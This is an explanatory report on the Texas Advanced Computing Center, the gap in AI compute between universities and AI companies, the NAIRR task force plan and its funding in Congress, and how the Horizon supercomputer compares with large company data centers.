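# The Texas Advanced Computing Center and the Academic AI Compute Gap

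## What is the Texas Advanced Computing Center, and what do its leaders say about academic AI compute?

The Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) runs supercomputers at the University of Texas at Austin and gives researchers across the United States time on them. It has operated since June 2001 and says it has more than 200 full-time staff, supports over 3,000 research projects a year and serves users at more than 450 institutions. Scientists have traditionally used its machines for simulations, modeling galaxies, earthquakes, storm surges and the movements of proteins. AI has taken a growing share of the work since the release of ChatGPT in 2022. This has brought TACC into a debate about compute, the processing power needed to train, run or study AI models. Leading AI companies have far more of it than universities do, a difference often called the academic compute gap. No American university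 has more computing power than UT Austin, so TACC is a useful case for examining how wide the gap is and what public machines can do about it. TACC provides infrastructure for science and is not an AI safety organization.

Most of TACC's money comes from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds much of the country's basic research. In the slides for *An Update on the NSF Leadership Class Computing Facility* (2026), TACC's executive director Dan Stanzione put federal funding for 2025 at $90 million, compared with $2.4 million from the university's base budget. Because the funding is public, he told a conference audience in 2024, "I mostly have to give it away" (Proffitt, *AI Ushers in HPC Revival Says TACC’s Dan Stanzione*, 2024). Researchers submit proposals for review, and successful applicants receive an allocation, which is a grant of computing time on a shared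 machine.

TACC doesn't have enough computing time to meet demand. Stanzione reports that a new job arrives every 7.5 seconds, that the machines are effectively full all year, and that no job may run for more than 48 hours. Users complain most often about waiting. He estimates that ending the wait would take about 80,000 servers and $2 billion in hardware. Counts of TACC's users vary, from more than 10,000 researchers a year on its history page to about 40,000 users in Stanzione's slides.

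TACC's *Opening The Future of Science* (2026) begins its account of the center's large machines of the past two decades with Ranger and the Stampede family. Frontera followed in 2019 and Vista, a more AI-focused system, in 2024. *Horizon Opens to Early Users* (Yarbrough, 2026) announced the opening of the newest machine, Horizon, to a first group of researchers on November 17, 2026. Horizon is the main machine of the Leadership-Class Computing Facility (LCCF), a long-term NSF investment that Stanzione leads, with John West as deputy director.

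### What the numbers measure

A supercomputer consists of many servers, called nodes, connected by a network fast enough for them to work together on one problem. Each node has one or more processors. Central processing units (CPUs) handle general-purpose computing. Graphics processing units (GPUs) do many similar calculations at once, and developers now use them to train and run most large AI models.

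Engineers measure a computer's speed in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations it performs each second on numbers with a fractional part. A petaflop/s is 10^15 FLOP/s, and an exaflop/s is 10^18. TACC's first machine ran at 50 billion FLOP/s, and Frontera reached 40 petaflop/s, which is 800,000 times as fast.

These figures mean little without the precision, which is the number of bits the machine uses for each number. Simulations usually need 64 bits (FP64), because small rounding errors add up over millions of steps. AI models can use 16 bits (FP16, or the related format BF16) and sometimes as few as 4 (FP4), which can represent at most sixteen values. The same chip runs much faster on shorter numbers. ATPESC (2026), a supercomputing course at Argonne National Laboratory, lists NVIDIA's B200 at 37 trillion operations per second in FP64, 4,500 trillion in FP16 and 18,000 trillion in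 FP4. A machine's AI rating can therefore be several hundred times its simulation rating on the same hardware, so a university's FP64 figure can't be meaningfully compared with a company's FP4 figure.

Stanzione has called Frontera a capability system, meaning one that can run a single very large job, and Stampede3 a capacity system, meaning one that can serve many users with smaller jobs. The Next Platform's *TACC’s “Horizon” Supercomputer Sets The Pace For Academic Science* (2025) points out, though, that TACC's big machines have had to do both. Training a large AI model is a capability job, and a center with thousands of projects in its queue can rarely give the whole machine to one of them.

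### The gap as its advocates describe it

In November 2024, Fei-Fei Li and Russell Wald, two leaders of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), told about 200 congressional staff members in Washington that universities were short of computing power for AI research. Kantrowitz, in *Universities, Woefully Under-Resourced for AI Research, Fight for Change*, reported that Stanford had about 300 GPUs, while Microsoft was aiming for 1.8 million by the end of that year, or about 6,000 for each one at Stanford. Wald said that even if every university in the country pooled its resources, they "could not build a version of ChatGPT right now".

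Stanford HAI's issue brief *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* compared university and company purchases of one chip, NVIDIA's H100. Harvard had announced 384, Princeton 300 and UT Austin 600. Meta announced 350,000 in the same week that Princeton made its announcement, and the startup xAI was training a model on 100,000.

These figures are from 2024, and the main comparison is uneven because it sets one university's own chips against the entire planned fleet of a company that rents computing to others, and leaves out shared national machines such as TACC's. Wald's supporting statistics are also somewhat unreliable. He told Kantrowitz that industry produced 22 significant AI breakthroughs in 2022 and academia three, but a news report carried by ITPro Today gives 32 machine learning models for industry and also three for academia. Even after generous corrections for these problems,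 the largest company purchases are still roughly 100 to 1,000 times the size of the largest campus ones.

Wald gave several reasons for public funding. University researchers can follow ideas that no investor would fund, as they did with GPS and the internet. They can train regulators, so that knowledge of AI extends beyond the companies. They also publish their work, while OpenAI and Google have stopped sharing their most advanced research. He and Li wanted Congress to make the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) permanent. NAIRR is a program to give researchers shared access to compute, data and models, and Stanzione sat on the federal task force that planned it.

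### Stanzione on AI and the chip market

Stanzione's case begins with the history of supercomputing. In *Letter From the Director*, his introduction to TACC's 2023 magazine, he wrote that generative AI could not exist without high-performance computing (HPC), or work on supercomputers. To train a model on thousands of chips, engineers must split it among servers that constantly exchange results. The supercomputing community had spent decades on that problem. In the early 1990s it wrote the Message Passing Interface (MPI), a standard for such exchanges. It also created the market for very fast networks and was the first to put GPUs to general use. The innovations behind AI "came out of public investment", Stanzione said in *How Public Investment in HPC Sparked the AI Boom*, a 2025 TACC podcast with Salazar.

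This history is broadly right, but the credit is more mixed than the slogan suggests. Stanzione himself attributes the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to Google, and says that supercomputing centers adopted GPUs by taking advantage of the market for games. The argument shows that companies once drew on open research they had not paid for, which is a reason to keep funding such research. It does not establish that the next advance needs public machines, and it gives little indication of how much compute the research requires.

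His second theme is that academic centers no longer have much influence over which chips are made. Stanzione (2023), in *Academic HPC in the Age of AI*, cited a forecast by the analysts Hyperion that annual spending in 2025 would be $300 billion on AI hardware and $10 billion on hardware built purely for scientific computing. He expected vendors to favor the larger market. "If the cloud folks won't buy it, it probably won't succeed", he said, so universities should buy what the cloud companies buy. Stanzione (2024), in *What’s Going On in High Performance Computing*, used a colleague's phrase, "gravity well", to describe AI. He expected no further gains in 64-bit speed, only in the lower precisions that AI uses.

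Stanzione wants scientific computing to adapt AI chips to its needs, as it once did with ordinary commercial computers. When the Cold War ended, government money for custom-built supercomputers ran out and most of their makers failed. Two NASA researchers then began the Beowulf project, which linked commercial computers into a cluster, and nearly every large machine since has followed that approach. The main technical obstacle with AI chips is precision. One way around it is emulation, in which software splits each 64-bit number into shorter pieces, multiplies the pieces on the chip's fast low-precision circuits and adds up the results. There is some evidence that this works. Stanzione (2026), in *Horizon*, reported test results of more than 120 petaflop/s in ordinary FP64 arithmetic and more than 300 with emulation. However, a benchmark is an easy case, and each scientific program will need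 its own accuracy check.

In 2023 Stanzione estimated that 90 percent of existing scientific code, and half of the workload, would not run on GPUs. He said that giving those users an AI-only machine was "a serious problem", and one that other centers were creating anyway. He promised that Horizon would have more than a million CPU cores. In a later interview for NJEdge's *Shaping the Future of Computational Science*, he guessed that 65 percent of users could now use GPUs, up from 40 percent five or six years before. Horizon has only partly met his promise on CPU cores so far. Its GPUs came first, and its CPU section is due in early 2027. His August 2026 slides list 4,750 nodes in that section, each with two 88-core processors, for a total of about 836,000 cores, not counting the CPUs paired with the GPUs.

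In 2025 he thought AI might replace some of the simulation workload, but almost certainly not all of it. By early 2026 he was convinced that AI agents, which can set up and launch computations themselves, would lead TACC to run more simulations.

### From rising tide to existential threat

Stanzione's view of the market has changed the most since 2023. In that year's letter, he hoped that public interest in AI would be a "rising tide" for all research computing. In *What's on the Horizon*, Stanzione (2025) listed "research computing slowly strangled by the AI behemoth" among the field's worries, and said of the plan to do science on AI chips, "We won't survive if we don't". In August 2026, he called prices and shortages an existential threat to academic computing.

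The figures behind that phrase come mostly from TACC's own bills and price quotes. For twenty years, a node in a large cluster cost $6,000 to $8,000; a node with four of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs costs about $120,000. A department could once buy 150 nodes with roughly a million dollars, but today it can buy eight. Each new node is far more powerful, but eight cannot serve 150 people at once, so capacity suffers even where total speed rises. The price of memory for Horizon's CPU section rose from $9.5 million to $95 million in eight months.

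Money alone would not solve this. By Stanzione's account, the four largest cloud companies are spending $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, compared with about $100 billion spent on servers worldwide in 2020. Manufacturers cannot expand that fast, and they serve customers with orders below a billion dollars last. He also said that more than half of scientific computing purchases are now cancelled, but he offered this only as a rumor. Stanzione has a stake in this because his center depends on federal grants, but he also buys this equipment for a living. His complaint bears directly on the Stanford argument because a grant that looked adequate when Congress debated it may buy only a fraction of the intended machine by the time it ships.

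His other remedy is efficiency. He argues that AI companies have neglected it in the race to be first and biggest, while scientific programmers learned it because they never had billions to spend. He cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which he estimates got three to four times the performance out of its hardware through better software. Such techniques would help universities do more with the compute they have, but would not necessarily narrow the gap, because richer laboratories can use them too.

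### AI risk, and two cases for public compute

Stanzione has said little about the dangers of AI. In the 2023 letter, he wrote that ChatGPT had many ramifications and added, in parentheses, that "hostile AI taking over the world is not one of them". He offered no argument, and the remark reads more like a passing joke than a considered position.

In his 2024 slides, he noted that no method exists for tracing a model's output to the input or process that produced it, and that "we have to tell it not to lie". He added that models may repeat private training data at any time, and that nobody can list what a model has memorized. In his view, this completely defeats federated learning, in which institutions such as hospitals train a shared model without handing over their records. He also said that most training data is poor, and in 2025 he raised the problem of verifying AI-written code. These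 problems would worry a scientist who wants to rely on AI as an instrument. Tracing outputs is also a central problem for safety researchers, who need to know why a model behaves as it does before they can trust it.

The same outlook shapes his case for public compute. In 2024 he warned that AI innovation was "increasingly locked in very few hands". His remedy was access for scientists, who he said should be able to use AI in their fields without hundreds of millions of dollars in infrastructure. He also cites cost, estimating that replacing TACC with commercial cloud services would cost $400 million to $500 million a year, and training, since over 100,000 of the more than 120,000 people who have used TACC were students. West, who ran the Defense Department's supercomputing program before he came to Texas, makes a similar case. When Horizon opened, he told Yarbrough that the software, storage,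 user support and training around the machine were meant to help researchers "turn its power into discovery".

People who want outside scrutiny of AI companies argue that public compute should let someone with no stake in a model's sales examine it, publish the results and advise regulators. Wald's plea included part of that argument. In his talks, Stanzione mainly describes AI companies as rival customers who drive up his prices, and hardly ever as developers whose products need checking. Science and scrutiny also differ in how much compute they need. A machine for astronomy only has to be big enough to model the galaxy cluster being studied, while a machine for scrutiny has to keep pace with the AI models being examined, and is of little use if the company withholds the model.

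NAIRR now combines both purposes. In September 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) announced that TACC would help the San Diego Supercomputer Center run NAIRR's operations center. NAIRR's stated goals include progress in AI interpretability, security and trust. In the announcement, Stanzione talked about bringing AI to new researchers and giving them a single, coordinated service.

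## What did the national task force recommend, and how much of it exists?

NAIRR began with the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, in which Congress directed NSF and the White House science office to form a task force to study whether the country should have a shared AI research resource and how to build one. The task force started work in June 2021. NSF lists twelve members, four each from government, universities and private organizations. Stanzione and Fei-Fei Li held two of the university seats. Li had helped design NAIRR before she and another Stanford leader pressed Congress in 2024 to make it permanent. Andrew Moore, who ran AI at Google Cloud, held one of the private seats.

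The members held 11 public meetings and consulted 65 experts. The White House's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force Releases Final Report* (2023) announced the final report on January 24, 2023. The report is a joint document and doesn't show which recommendations Stanzione favored. The members did not reach consensus on at least one point, since only a majority backed NSF as the program's home agency.

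### The $2.6 billion plan

The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) proposed a federation in which universities, national laboratories and companies would supply the computers and data, and federal agencies would pay them. A central operating body outside the government would run a single website for applications, set common rules and help users.

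The Task Force put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years, including $2.25 billion for the resource providers. The operating body would receive about $60 million a year and an outside evaluator $5 million. Because AI hardware ages quickly, agencies would invest $750 million in a new group of providers every two years and keep each group for six years. No award could exceed $200 million, of which about $90 million would buy equipment and the rest would run it. Each round would have at least six winners, and no more than three could receive the maximum.

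A newcomer could ask for about $1,000 worth of computing and get an answer from staff within two weeks. Larger requests would go to review panels that met every quarter. The small grants would not have paid for much computing. At a House hearing covered in *AI Research Advocates Seek to Democratize US Supercomputing Infrastructure* (McKenzie, 2024), Chaouki Abdallah of Georgia Tech described a researcher who switched to a newer version of ChatGPT and used up an institute's monthly budget, also $1,000, in a day.

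### How much computing the plan called for

The Task Force wanted NAIRR to have both capacity and capability. Its capacity goal at launch was 48 to 60 million hours on four-GPU nodes, enough for 50,000 researchers and students to use 1,000 hours each. The goal rose to 140 to 180 million hours, for 150,000 people, near the end of the second year. That date is hard to reconcile with a schedule that funded only a third of the capacity every two years.

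The Task Force never stated outright that these were hours per year. It did offer an alternative version of the first goal, in which 25,000 researchers would share the machines with up to 40 teams "per year" working at the scale of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. That wording implies a yearly figure. One GPU running without pause supplies 8,760 hours a year, so the first goal converts as follows:

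- 48 million node-hours × 4 GPUs ÷ 8,760 ≈ 22,000 GPUs
- 60 million node-hours × 4 GPUs ÷ 8,760 ≈ 27,000 GPUs

By the same calculation, the second goal needs 64,000 to 82,000 GPUs. Horizon's 4,000 GPUs can supply about 35 million GPU-hours a year, which is 15 to 18 percent of the first goal and 5 or 6 percent of the second. These percentages understate Horizon's capacity, because each of its GPUs does several times the work of those in use when the Task Force made its estimate. If each does about six times the work, Horizon alone could match the first goal. However, Horizon also serves TACC's other users, including astronomers and chemists, so NAIRR's users can expect only a share of its capacity.

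The Task Force asked for at least one machine "capable of training 1 trillion-parameter models". Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. The target was modest even in 2023, since the Task Force itself noted that Google had built a 1.6 trillion-parameter model in 2021 and a Beijing laboratory had built a slightly larger one soon after. It was also loose, because the compute needed for training depends on the amount of data as well as the number of parameters, and the Task Force set no time limit. A slow machine with enough memory could technically have met it. Even at full size, the plan would have let universities repeat work that companies had done several years earlier, so it was more a plan for broad access than for keeping up with frontier models, the most capable of their time.

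The budget looks small for the number of people it would serve. To estimate costs, the NAIRR Task Force took one agency's spending on advanced computing from 2016 to 2021 and adjusted it for computing time that researchers requested but could not get. This came to just over $1 billion for about 19,000 users, or $53 million per thousand users. At that rate, $2.25 billion would cover about 42,000 users over six years. That is close to the first goal but far below 150,000, and the Task Force did not reconcile the two numbers of users.

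GPU prices have risen since the plan was written. Under the Task Force's rule, about 45 percent of each $750 million round, or $340 million, would go toward buying equipment. That is $12,000 to $15,000 per GPU for 22,000 to 27,000 GPUs. Stanzione's 2026 price for a four-GPU node is equivalent to $30,000 per GPU, so the same money would now buy about 11,000. The Task Force noted that its figures did not account for inflation. The comparison is rough, because NAIRR would also have used existing machines and the newer chips are much faster.

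### The pilot and the operations center

The Task Force had suggested starting with a pilot on existing machines while agencies built the permanent system. President Biden ordered one in October 2023, and NSF launched it on January 24, 2024. Congress had provided no new money, so NSF used its existing budget and asked companies to donate computing and services. The Texas Advanced Computing Center's *NSF Selects TACC Supercomputers for National AI Research Resource Pilot* lists Frontera and Lonestar6 among the six national computing resources in the pilot from the start. Another was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which the Department of Energy had planned to retire at the end of 2023 but kept running for some months without extra funds. At the 2024 hearing, the committee's chairman asked what would replace Summit, and the laboratory's representative had no firm answer.

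Bruch reports that the pilot connected about 900 research teams and educators with AI resources in its first two and a half years. NSF counts more than 800 research projects and "thousands of innovators and students". It had earlier counted 6,000 students. The Task Force's figure of 50,000 refers to individuals, so the team totals can't be compared with it directly. But even if each of the 900 teams had ten people and all 6,000 students were additional, the pilot would have reached 15,000 people over its whole life, less than a third of the number the Task Force wanted to serve at launch.

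Tess deBlanc-Knowles, who had co-chaired the Task Force before moving to NSF, told the hearing that the pilot's success should be judged mainly by how many underserved researchers it reached and how varied their projects were. The pilot has done reasonably well on the first measure, with users in all 50 states, but both are poor measures of capability. At the same hearing, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that NAIRR reserve part of its resources for a few very large projects each year, so that those researchers would not run into computing limits. That would have meant turning away many of the smaller users NSF planned to count.

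The pilot was due to end in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026). NSF has instead begun to make it permanent through the operations center that TACC is helping San Diego run. TACC's main job is to build the portal, the website where researchers will find and request resources, using software from its own systems.

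The operations center corresponds to the operating body in the Task Force's plan but is much smaller. NSF is giving it $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year. That is about an eighth of what the Task Force recommended and less than the $10 million a year it had set aside for the portal and technical integration alone. According to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, a summary of NSF's call for proposals, the award pays for operations and coordination and can't be used to buy infrastructure, so the center can make it easier to apply for time on existing computers but can't add new ones.

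Horizon is the closest match to the large public machine that the Task Force wanted, but NSF pays for it through the LCCF rather than from a NAIRR appropriation. According to The Daily Texan's *NSF awards university nearly half million dollars to contribute to supercomputer project* (2026), NSF plans to spend nearly half a billion dollars on the project, had provided $247 million by February 2026, and is contributing $72 million for fiscal 2026. The article's headline mistakenly says "million" instead of "billion". NSF has described the LCCF as a key element of a future NAIRR, and Stanzione expects it to supply computing that NAIRR's users will need.

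Part of the hardware in the plan therefore exists, but under another name and budget. The Task Force wanted at least 18 providers, with a limit of $200 million each, while Horizon puts more than twice that into one project. A single large machine suits the biggest training jobs better than a dozen small ones would, but NAIRR's users have to share it.

### Congress and the money

The Task Force drafted a bill that would have authorized $440 million a year from fiscal 2023 to 2028. Members of both parties introduced the first CREATE AI Act in July 2023 to establish NAIRR in law, and the House Science Committee approved it in September 2024 (Axios, 2024). It did not become law, so its sponsors had to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

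The newer House version drops the plan's central feature, new appropriations. It would instead fund NAIRR through donations from federal agencies and industry, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan senators renew their push to codify NAIRR*. The House Science Committee approved this version by 29 votes to 0 in June 2026. The Senate's bill dates from April 29, 2026, when it went to committee, according to BillTrack50's *CREATE AI Act* (2026). Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) describes a much broader House proposal that would also establish NAIRR. That proposal is far more contentious than the bill the committee approved because it would override state AI laws for three years.

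The House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) lists no step after committee approval. McDaniel (2026), in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*, reported in September that the House had gone home until after the November elections. That left only a few weeks for a vote. Any bill that has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, as the first one did. NAIRR can continue without the act. FedScoop notes that the pilot stayed open even after President Trump revoked the order that had created it. The act would give the program a legal basis that a later NSF director could not easily remove, but the House version would not give it a budget.

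In the meantime, Congress has provided $30 million for the NAIRR pilot in fiscal 2026, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*. The spending package became law on January 23, 2026 (National Academies, *2026 CJS Summary and Hidden Gems*, 2026). The $30 million is about 7 percent of the $440 million a year that the Task Force proposed, and less than half of what NSF is putting into Horizon over the same period.

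NAIRR's funding for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, is less clear. The administration asked Congress to cut NSF's total budget by 54.7 percent, to $3.96 billion, according to the American Educational Research Association's *President's FY 2027 Budget Request Proposes Deep Cuts to Education Research*. The request is a poor guide to the outcome, because Congress gave NSF $8.75 billion for 2026, more than twice what the administration had requested, according to a University of Colorado budget summary. But a $30 million program is easy to trim when its agency is under this much pressure.

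### Dependence on company clouds

Supporters want NAIRR to give researchers an alternative to the largest AI companies. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee and a sponsor of the first CREATE AI Act, said at the 2024 hearing that AI research "should not be owned by the biggest companies in the world". Yet NAIRR depends on some of those companies for computing. If agencies rent time on commercial clouds, public money goes to the firms NAIRR is meant to counterbalance. Researchers also learn those firms' tools and store data on their systems, which makes it harder to leave.

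The NAIRR Task Force proposed a mix of public machines and commercial clouds, funded mainly by the federal government, with negotiated discounts for researchers. It saw advantages in commercial clouds because they could offer the newest chips quickly and already held large public datasets. But it set no minimum share for public machines and left the balance to the results of each funding round. It also listed what partners might gain from contributing, including a supply of recruits and the chance to learn from users' research. The companies that already hire the most AI researchers would gain the most from these benefits.

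The $375 million a year for resource providers was the safeguard in this design. Without that money, the pilot has relied heavily on donations. NSF lists $30 million in support from NVIDIA, most of it computing on NVIDIA's cloud service, and $20 million in credits for Microsoft's cloud. Together these pledges exceed the $30 million Congress provided for 2026, although they cover the whole pilot and probably reflect list prices. Donors also choose the terms. Anthropic, for example, offered ten researchers access to its Claude model, all for projects related to climate change. Another partner pledged one million GPU-hours, which is a large amount for a few research groups but only about 0.5% of the Task Force's first yearly goal.

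Some of this dependence is hard to avoid, because researchers need a company's cooperation to study its closed model, however many public machines there are. The objection to this dependence is much stronger for work that needs only computing time, where a machine like Horizon reduces NAIRR's reliance on donated cloud credits.

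## How do Vista and Horizon compare with company data centers?

TACC opened Vista in the summer of 2024 as a bridge between its older flagship, Frontera, and Horizon. Vista has 600 nodes with one NVIDIA Grace-Hopper chip each and 260 nodes with only CPUs. The Grace-Hopper chip combines a CPU with a GPU of the same generation as the H100. Vista had run 697,000 jobs by early 2026, according to Stanzione. TACC later added 72 GPUs from NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, so that research teams could test their programs on the chips Horizon would use.

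Horizon is much larger. TACC's *Horizon User Guide* (2026) lists 1,000 GPU nodes, each with four Blackwell GPUs and two CPUs, as well as 4,750 CPU nodes still to come. The GPU section reached 132 petaflop/s on High-Performance Linpack, a test in which a computer solves a huge system of equations in FP64. That put Horizon 24th overall and first among US universities on the November 2026 TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers.

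TACC lost its position as home to the country's fastest academic machine in June, though Yarbrough later wrote that TACC "continues to be home" to the fastest one. Texas A&M Stories' *Texas A&M supercomputer named most powerful among US universities* (2026) reported that Texas A&M's VISION then led US universities, at number 66 in the world. VISION appears to be the $45 million system of 760 Hopper GPUs that *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) described when it was still planned. If so, 760 GPUs were enough to lead American universities five months before Horizon opened.

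NSF initially invested $457 million in construction (AIwire, *NSF Announces $457 Million Leadership-Class Computing Facility at UT Austin*, 2024). The computer itself cost less, because that budget also covers data center rent and other running costs, according to The Next Platform. TACC spent 60 percent of its money on CPUs, which will supply only about 20 percent of the performance (Schopf, *The Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC), the NSF Leadership Class Computing Facility*, 2026). It did so because of Stanzione's commitment to simulation users. TACC expected only about 40 percent of the scientific problems it designed Horizon around to use GPUs by 2026.

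### Horizon's shrinking FP64 figure

The Next Platform had expected Horizon to reach a peak of 400 petaflop/s in FP64, but TACC announced 300 in November 2025. A TACC specification page gave 360. Yarbrough now projects 180 for the complete machine.

The last number, 180 petaflop/s, looks more like a forecast of the Linpack score once the CPUs are running than a peak. Based on the user guide's figures, the GPUs have a combined peak of 160 petaflop/s, and the CPU nodes, at 13 trillion operations per second each, would add about 62, for a total of 222. Even that total is a quarter below what TACC announced a year ago. TACC did not explain the first reduction, which The Next Platform suspected was related to the rising cost of GPU systems.

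Throughout these revisions, TACC kept promising ten times Frontera's simulation speed. Horizon's Linpack result so far is less than six times Frontera's, which Shu and colleagues put at 23.5 petaflop/s. TACC says Linpack is the wrong test. It chose about ten scientific programs from roughly 140 proposals and will judge Horizon by how well those run. TACC expects scientific programs to run 15 to 20 times as fast on Horizon as on Frontera. One group that models quantum materials has already reported a 30-fold speedup on Vista's GPUs, but it spent three years rewriting its code for GPUs, so not all of the speedup comes from the hardware.

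### What 20 exaflop/s means

TACC advertises 20 exaflop/s at BF16 for AI. Divided among 4,000 GPUs, that is 5 petaflop/s each, the same speed NVIDIA (2026) lists for this chip in its Blackwell datasheet. But according to a footnote there, this figure assumes sparsity, and the ordinary "dense" speed is half as high.

Sparsity is a shortcut for models in which many parameters are zero. If two of every four parameters are zero, the chip can skip them and finish in half the time. Developers can prune a finished model to fit this pattern, but in ordinary training nearly all parameters are nonzero, so the shortcut doesn't help. A realistic peak for training on Horizon is therefore 10 exaflop/s. TACC's figure of 80 exaflop/s at FP4 also assumes sparsity, as do the FP16 and FP4 speeds given earlier for NVIDIA's B200.

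### Horizon beside the largest AI sites

Epoch AI, a research organization, estimates the size of AI data centers from satellite images, permits and other evidence. It measures size in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of an NVIDIA H100 at 8-bit precision without sparsity, or 1,979 trillion operations per second. Each of Horizon's GPUs equals about 2.5 H100s, so Horizon has roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Vista has about 600, or nearly 800 with the test GPUs. The company figures below are Epoch AI's estimates from late November 2026.

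| Machine or site | Main users | H100-equivalents | Power (megawatts) | Compute relative to Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vista | Academic researchers | 600 | not given | 0.06 |
| Horizon | Academic researchers | 10,000 | 13 | 1 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | OpenAI, Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 | 77 |
| Meta Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 676 | 77 |
| Amazon New Carlisle | Anthropic | 818,000 | 1,037 | 82 |
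| Stargate Abilene | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 824 | 102 |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI, Anthropic and others | 1,475,000 | 1,246 | 148 |

Epoch AI expects its compute estimates for record-holding sites to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 about 80 percent of the time. An error of that size hardly matters when the ratio is near 150. The decision to favor CPUs doesn't explain the gap either. If TACC had spent everything on GPUs at the same price, it might have bought 10,000, or about 25,000 H100-equivalents, which is still less than 2 percent of Colossus 2.

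The power figures show a similar gap. TACC estimates that all of Horizon draws 13 megawatts, of which the 28 GPU racks account for only about 6. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates Colossus 2's capacity at 946 megawatts on November 6, with an increase of 300 megawatts, equal to 23 Horizons, by the end of that month. With that increase, Colossus 2 can draw almost 100 times as much power as all of Horizon and about 200 times as much as its GPU racks.

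A company doesn't necessarily use a whole site for one training run, and much of its compute goes to answering customers' requests. Horizon's users do only research, so a fairer comparison is with the compute each developer uses for research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated total compute at the end of 2025 at 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's main AI lab and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Some of these estimates are loose, and Google DeepMind's could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and the rest to serve customers. That half is about 870,000 H100-equivalents, or nearly 90 times Horizon's compute.

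In the year since, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, more than 100 times NSF's $457 million construction award.

### How fast the gap is growing

Shu and colleagues estimate that computing capacity grows 18 percent a year at US universities, 43 percent at national laboratories and 78 percent in industry. At those rates, universities double their capacity in about four years and industry in 14 months. Epoch AI found that the record for the largest AI site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a 3.3-fold increase each year. When it varied the data to allow for errors, most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year. These figures track only the largest site at each date, not the growth of the whole industry.

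TACC has done much better than the university average. In August 2024, soon after Vista opened, the largest site in Epoch AI's data had about 80,000 H100-equivalents, 130 times as many as Vista. Colossus 2 now has about 150 times as many as Horizon. The ratio between the largest company site and TACC's best AI machine hardly changed over those two years.

The gap between Horizon and the largest company data centers will probably widen, because public centers make large upgrades infrequently. Frontera was TACC's main machine for seven years, and Horizon's second phase will add CPUs, which contribute little to AI training. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, but it projects that Meta's Hyperion site will have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2028, about 370 times as much computing power as Horizon.

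### The Energy Department's machines

The Department of Energy, another public owner of large computers, has three machines that each exceed one exaflop/s on Linpack. Shu and colleagues list Aurora at Argonne National Laboratory at 1.01 exaflop/s, Frontier at Oak Ridge at 1.35 and El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore at 1.74. These scores are 8 to 13 times Horizon's. The Next Platform asked why the NSF's flagship center did not also get a machine of this class.

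Academic researchers can use some of this capacity. The DOE Office of Science's *Call for Proposals* offers an estimated 20 million node-hours on Frontier for 2026–27 through a single program. At four GPUs per node, that is 80 million GPU-hours, more than twice what Horizon can supply in a year, although Frontier's GPUs date from 2022 and are slower. El Capitan, by contrast, is mainly for simulating nuclear weapons. The department is also adding machines for AI. In November, Amir (2026) reported in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* that Lux, at Oak Ridge, had become the first working supercomputer of the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up science with AI.

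Public machines thus vary widely, and a university team with the right kind of project may get more GPU-hours at Oak Ridge than in Texas. But even the largest public machines are much closer in size to Horizon than to the leading company sites. El Capitan uses nearly 30 megawatts, about twice as much as Horizon and a fortieth of what Colossus 2 can draw.

### What Horizon could train

Training a language model takes roughly six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, or word fragment, in the training data. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, so only those parameters count. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 32 billion per token and trains on 15.5 trillion tokens needs 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A dense trillion-parameter model, which uses every parameter for each token, needs 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train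 on 20 trillion tokens.

Chips never reach their peak speed in training because they spend time waiting for data and for one another. At 40 percent of its 10 exaflop/s peak, all of Horizon would perform about 3.5 × 10^23 operations a day. The last column below divides Horizon's time by 148, which optimistically assumes that all of Colossus 2 could work on one run with the same efficiency.

| Training run | FLOP | All of Horizon | All of Colossus 2 |
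|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10^23 | 22 hours | 9 minutes |
| Trillion parameters, 32 billion in use | 3 × 10^24 | 9 days | 1.4 hours |
| Dense trillion parameters | 1.2 × 10^26 | 11 to 12 months | 2.3 days |
| Grok 4, the largest known run | 5 × 10^26 | 4 years | 10 days |

The figure for Grok 4, an xAI model, is Epoch AI's mid-2026 estimate for the largest training run it knew of. Horizon would meet the Task Force's target of training trillion-parameter models, but training one could take nine days or a year, depending on its design. Training at 8-bit precision, where it works, could cut all these times by up to half.

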